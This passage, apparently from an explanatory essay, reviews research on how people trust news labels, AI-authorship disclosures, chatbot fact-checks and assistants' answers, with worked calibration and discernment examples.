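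The extra trust came mainly from the explanation in the note, not from a general preference for ordinary users over professional fact-checkers. An explanation is a better basis for trust than a bare flag from somebody readers can't identify, because they can examine it. Trust in notes on COVID-19 vaccines also seems well placed, since experts judged nearly all of a sample of them to be accurate. But a false note can contain an explanation too, and a reader who never follows its links may find it just as convincing.

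### Labels that identify AI text

Studies of automated news had reached inconsistent conclusions even before ChatGPT appeared. Some found that readers trusted articles less when they thought a computer had written them, and others found no difference or a preference for the computer. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies and found only small differences. Most of the studies covered short reports full of numbers, such as weather forecasts and company results.

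Later experiments used more varied material. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave participants one of three AI-generated articles, about the film *Barbie*, an international summit or a criminal investigation into the American president's son. Some versions disclosed that AI had been used, and some listed the articles the AI had drawn on. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labelled true and false headlines written by humans and by AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used an article about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, and added a line to some copies saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. A master's thesis, *Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship*, compared human and AI bylines.

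| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the AI label or byline |
|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | 1,483 Americans | Trust in the outlet fell from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10, with no detectable change in perceived accuracy |
| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 Americans and Britons | Perceived accuracy fell by a third as much as with the label "false" |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | Perceived accuracy fell by 0.163 on a five-point scale |
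| *Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship* | 262 people recruited online | Readers found the stories less credible than those with human bylines |

Altay and Gilardi's experiment is the most informative of these about discernment. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. The label made readers more cautious but no better at telling which headlines to doubt. That caution could still be justified if AI-written news is less accurate on average, but it would be a mistake if the labeled source is usually right.

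Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to readers' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines without human help or supervision. This resembles Goldberg's reasoning about newspapers, since readers seem to be reacting to the apparent absence of an editor. Toff and Simon's results fit the same explanation, because the loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists gather and check it. These people have the most reason to think that automation removes something valuable.

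In Toff and Simon's experiment, listing the sources largely cancelled the loss of trust caused by disclosing AI use, and in the thesis, a detailed note on the reporting process raised credibility. Both disclosures give readers something to check. But an outlet that admits using AI can end up less trusted than one that hides it. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants wanted news organisations to disclose their use of AI, yet on average they trusted an outlet less when it did.

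Part of the reaction to the AI label may come from unfamiliarity. The label had a smaller effect on perceived accuracy when Wang and colleagues explained beforehand what generative AI was and how news organisations were using it. They ran their survey in mid-2024, when about half of their respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology. Toff and Simon's participants knew more about it, which may be why the label did not change how accurate they thought an article was. People who have since become used to AI may react less to such labels, whether or not the articles have become more accurate.

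The label in Wang and colleagues' experiment also made people less interested in basic income but did not change their support for it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested persuasion more directly in 2025. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them or how accurate they thought the messages were.

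On the assurance view, a human expert who vouches for a claim gives people a reason to believe it that a machine cannot give. Gallegos and colleagues' participants did not respond as though this reason mattered, but the view could still be right because it is about what people ought to believe. Readers can also judge the reasons in a policy argument for themselves. The woman with the headache cannot judge a warning about warfarin this way, so who wrote it might matter more to her.

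### AI as a judge of other people's claims

People also use chatbots to check what others say, and they can give a chatbot's verdict a great deal of weight. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants rated news headlines that ChatGPT had labelled accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. The researchers report the effect as an *F* statistic, which compares the variation between the four labels with the variation among ratings under the same label. One can convert it into a share of the variation with

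*F* × *d*₁/(*F* × *d*₁ + *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of labels and of ratings. Here *F* is 831.62, *d*₁ is 3 and *d*₂ is 5,062, so the labels account for about 33% of the variation that other factors in the analysis leave unexplained. The participants' politics affected how they responded to the labels, but the same formula gives less than 1% for that effect.

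The BBC's name explained less than 1% of the variation in the WhatsApp experiment. The two figures do not show that people trust ChatGPT more than the BBC, because ChatGPT's label stated whether the headline was accurate, whereas the BBC's logo only suggested where a message came from. A BBC fact-check that called a message false might have had a much larger effect.

A wrong AI verdict can make people doubt a true claim. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), some participants could choose whether to see an AI system's fact-check of each headline. When the system wrongly called a true headline false, those who looked at the check believed the headline 0.20 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who did not. The two groups hardly differed when the system correctly recognised a true headline, so the wrong verdict probably caused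 most of the difference.

Those who looked at the checks also believed false headlines more, by 0.24, even when the system had correctly called them false. Participants chose which checks to see, so they may have looked up headlines they already found plausible. This is more likely than a correct verdict of "false" having made them more credulous. A similar selection problem affects any survey that compares people who consult assistants with people who don't.

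### Whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined how well people judge an assistant's answers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups had multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others had trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

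The researchers used one measure for the amount of trust and another for discernment. For the amount of trust, they grouped the estimates by level and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) |*cₘ* − *aₘ*|,

where *nₘ* is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total number, *cₘ* is the average confidence in the group and *aₘ* is the share of its answers that were right. For discernment, they used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

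Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 42 of them are. She gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and 22 are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14, all of it from overconfidence. Her AUC, counting ties as half, is about 0.58, so her confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

The real participants told right answers from wrong ones about as well as this imaginary user, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities the models calculated for their own answers did much better, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not convey it to readers. People given multiple-choice answers were also too confident in them overall.

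The experiment may exaggerate users' overconfidence in ordinary life. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected the accuracy she was used to would have looked overconfident. Current assistants are also far more accurate than these models, which may make high trust more reasonable on average. But people have not necessarily become better at spotting the remaining errors, which may well be harder to notice.

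A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

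Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as those that expressed doubt when confidence was low. Both calibration and discernment improved. Companies could therefore make users' trust more rational by changing how assistants express doubt, without changing the answers.

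Better discernment did not make participants' own answers more accurate, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. This supports the preemptionists' advice, at least for people without specialist knowledge. Users who learn that an answer is doubtful still need another source.

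### What people infer from another system's mistake

Trust based on a record should go down after a mistake, but a hearer has to decide whose record the mistake counts against. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung examined this in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, published in 2023. They told participants about a failure by an AI system or a human in a public service, such as the allocation of government benefits, and then asked about a different AI system or a different human. Participants generalized from the failure more when judging the second AI system than when judging the second human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans.

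Whether it is rational to trust every assistant less after one makes a mistake depends on how alike the assistants are. Suppose a user thinks that assistants in general are either 95% or 80% accurate about medicines, and that both are equally likely. She expects an accuracy of 87.5%. If one assistant then gives her a wrong answer, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8, and she should expect an accuracy of 83% from every assistant. If she thinks instead that each company's assistant has its own accuracy, unrelated to the others', she should lower her estimate only for the one that made the mistake.

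One assistant's mistakes are some evidence about another's reliability, because Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their errors. But people would be wrong to treat all assistants as interchangeable, since some made several times as many errors as others in Forum AI's test.

Longoni and colleagues' participants judged separate systems, so the experiments do not show how people respond when a company replaces the model behind a familiar name. People who see all AI systems as alike may hold the old model's errors against a new one that no longer makes them, while people who recognise the same name and friendly manner may give the new model credit for the old one's answers.
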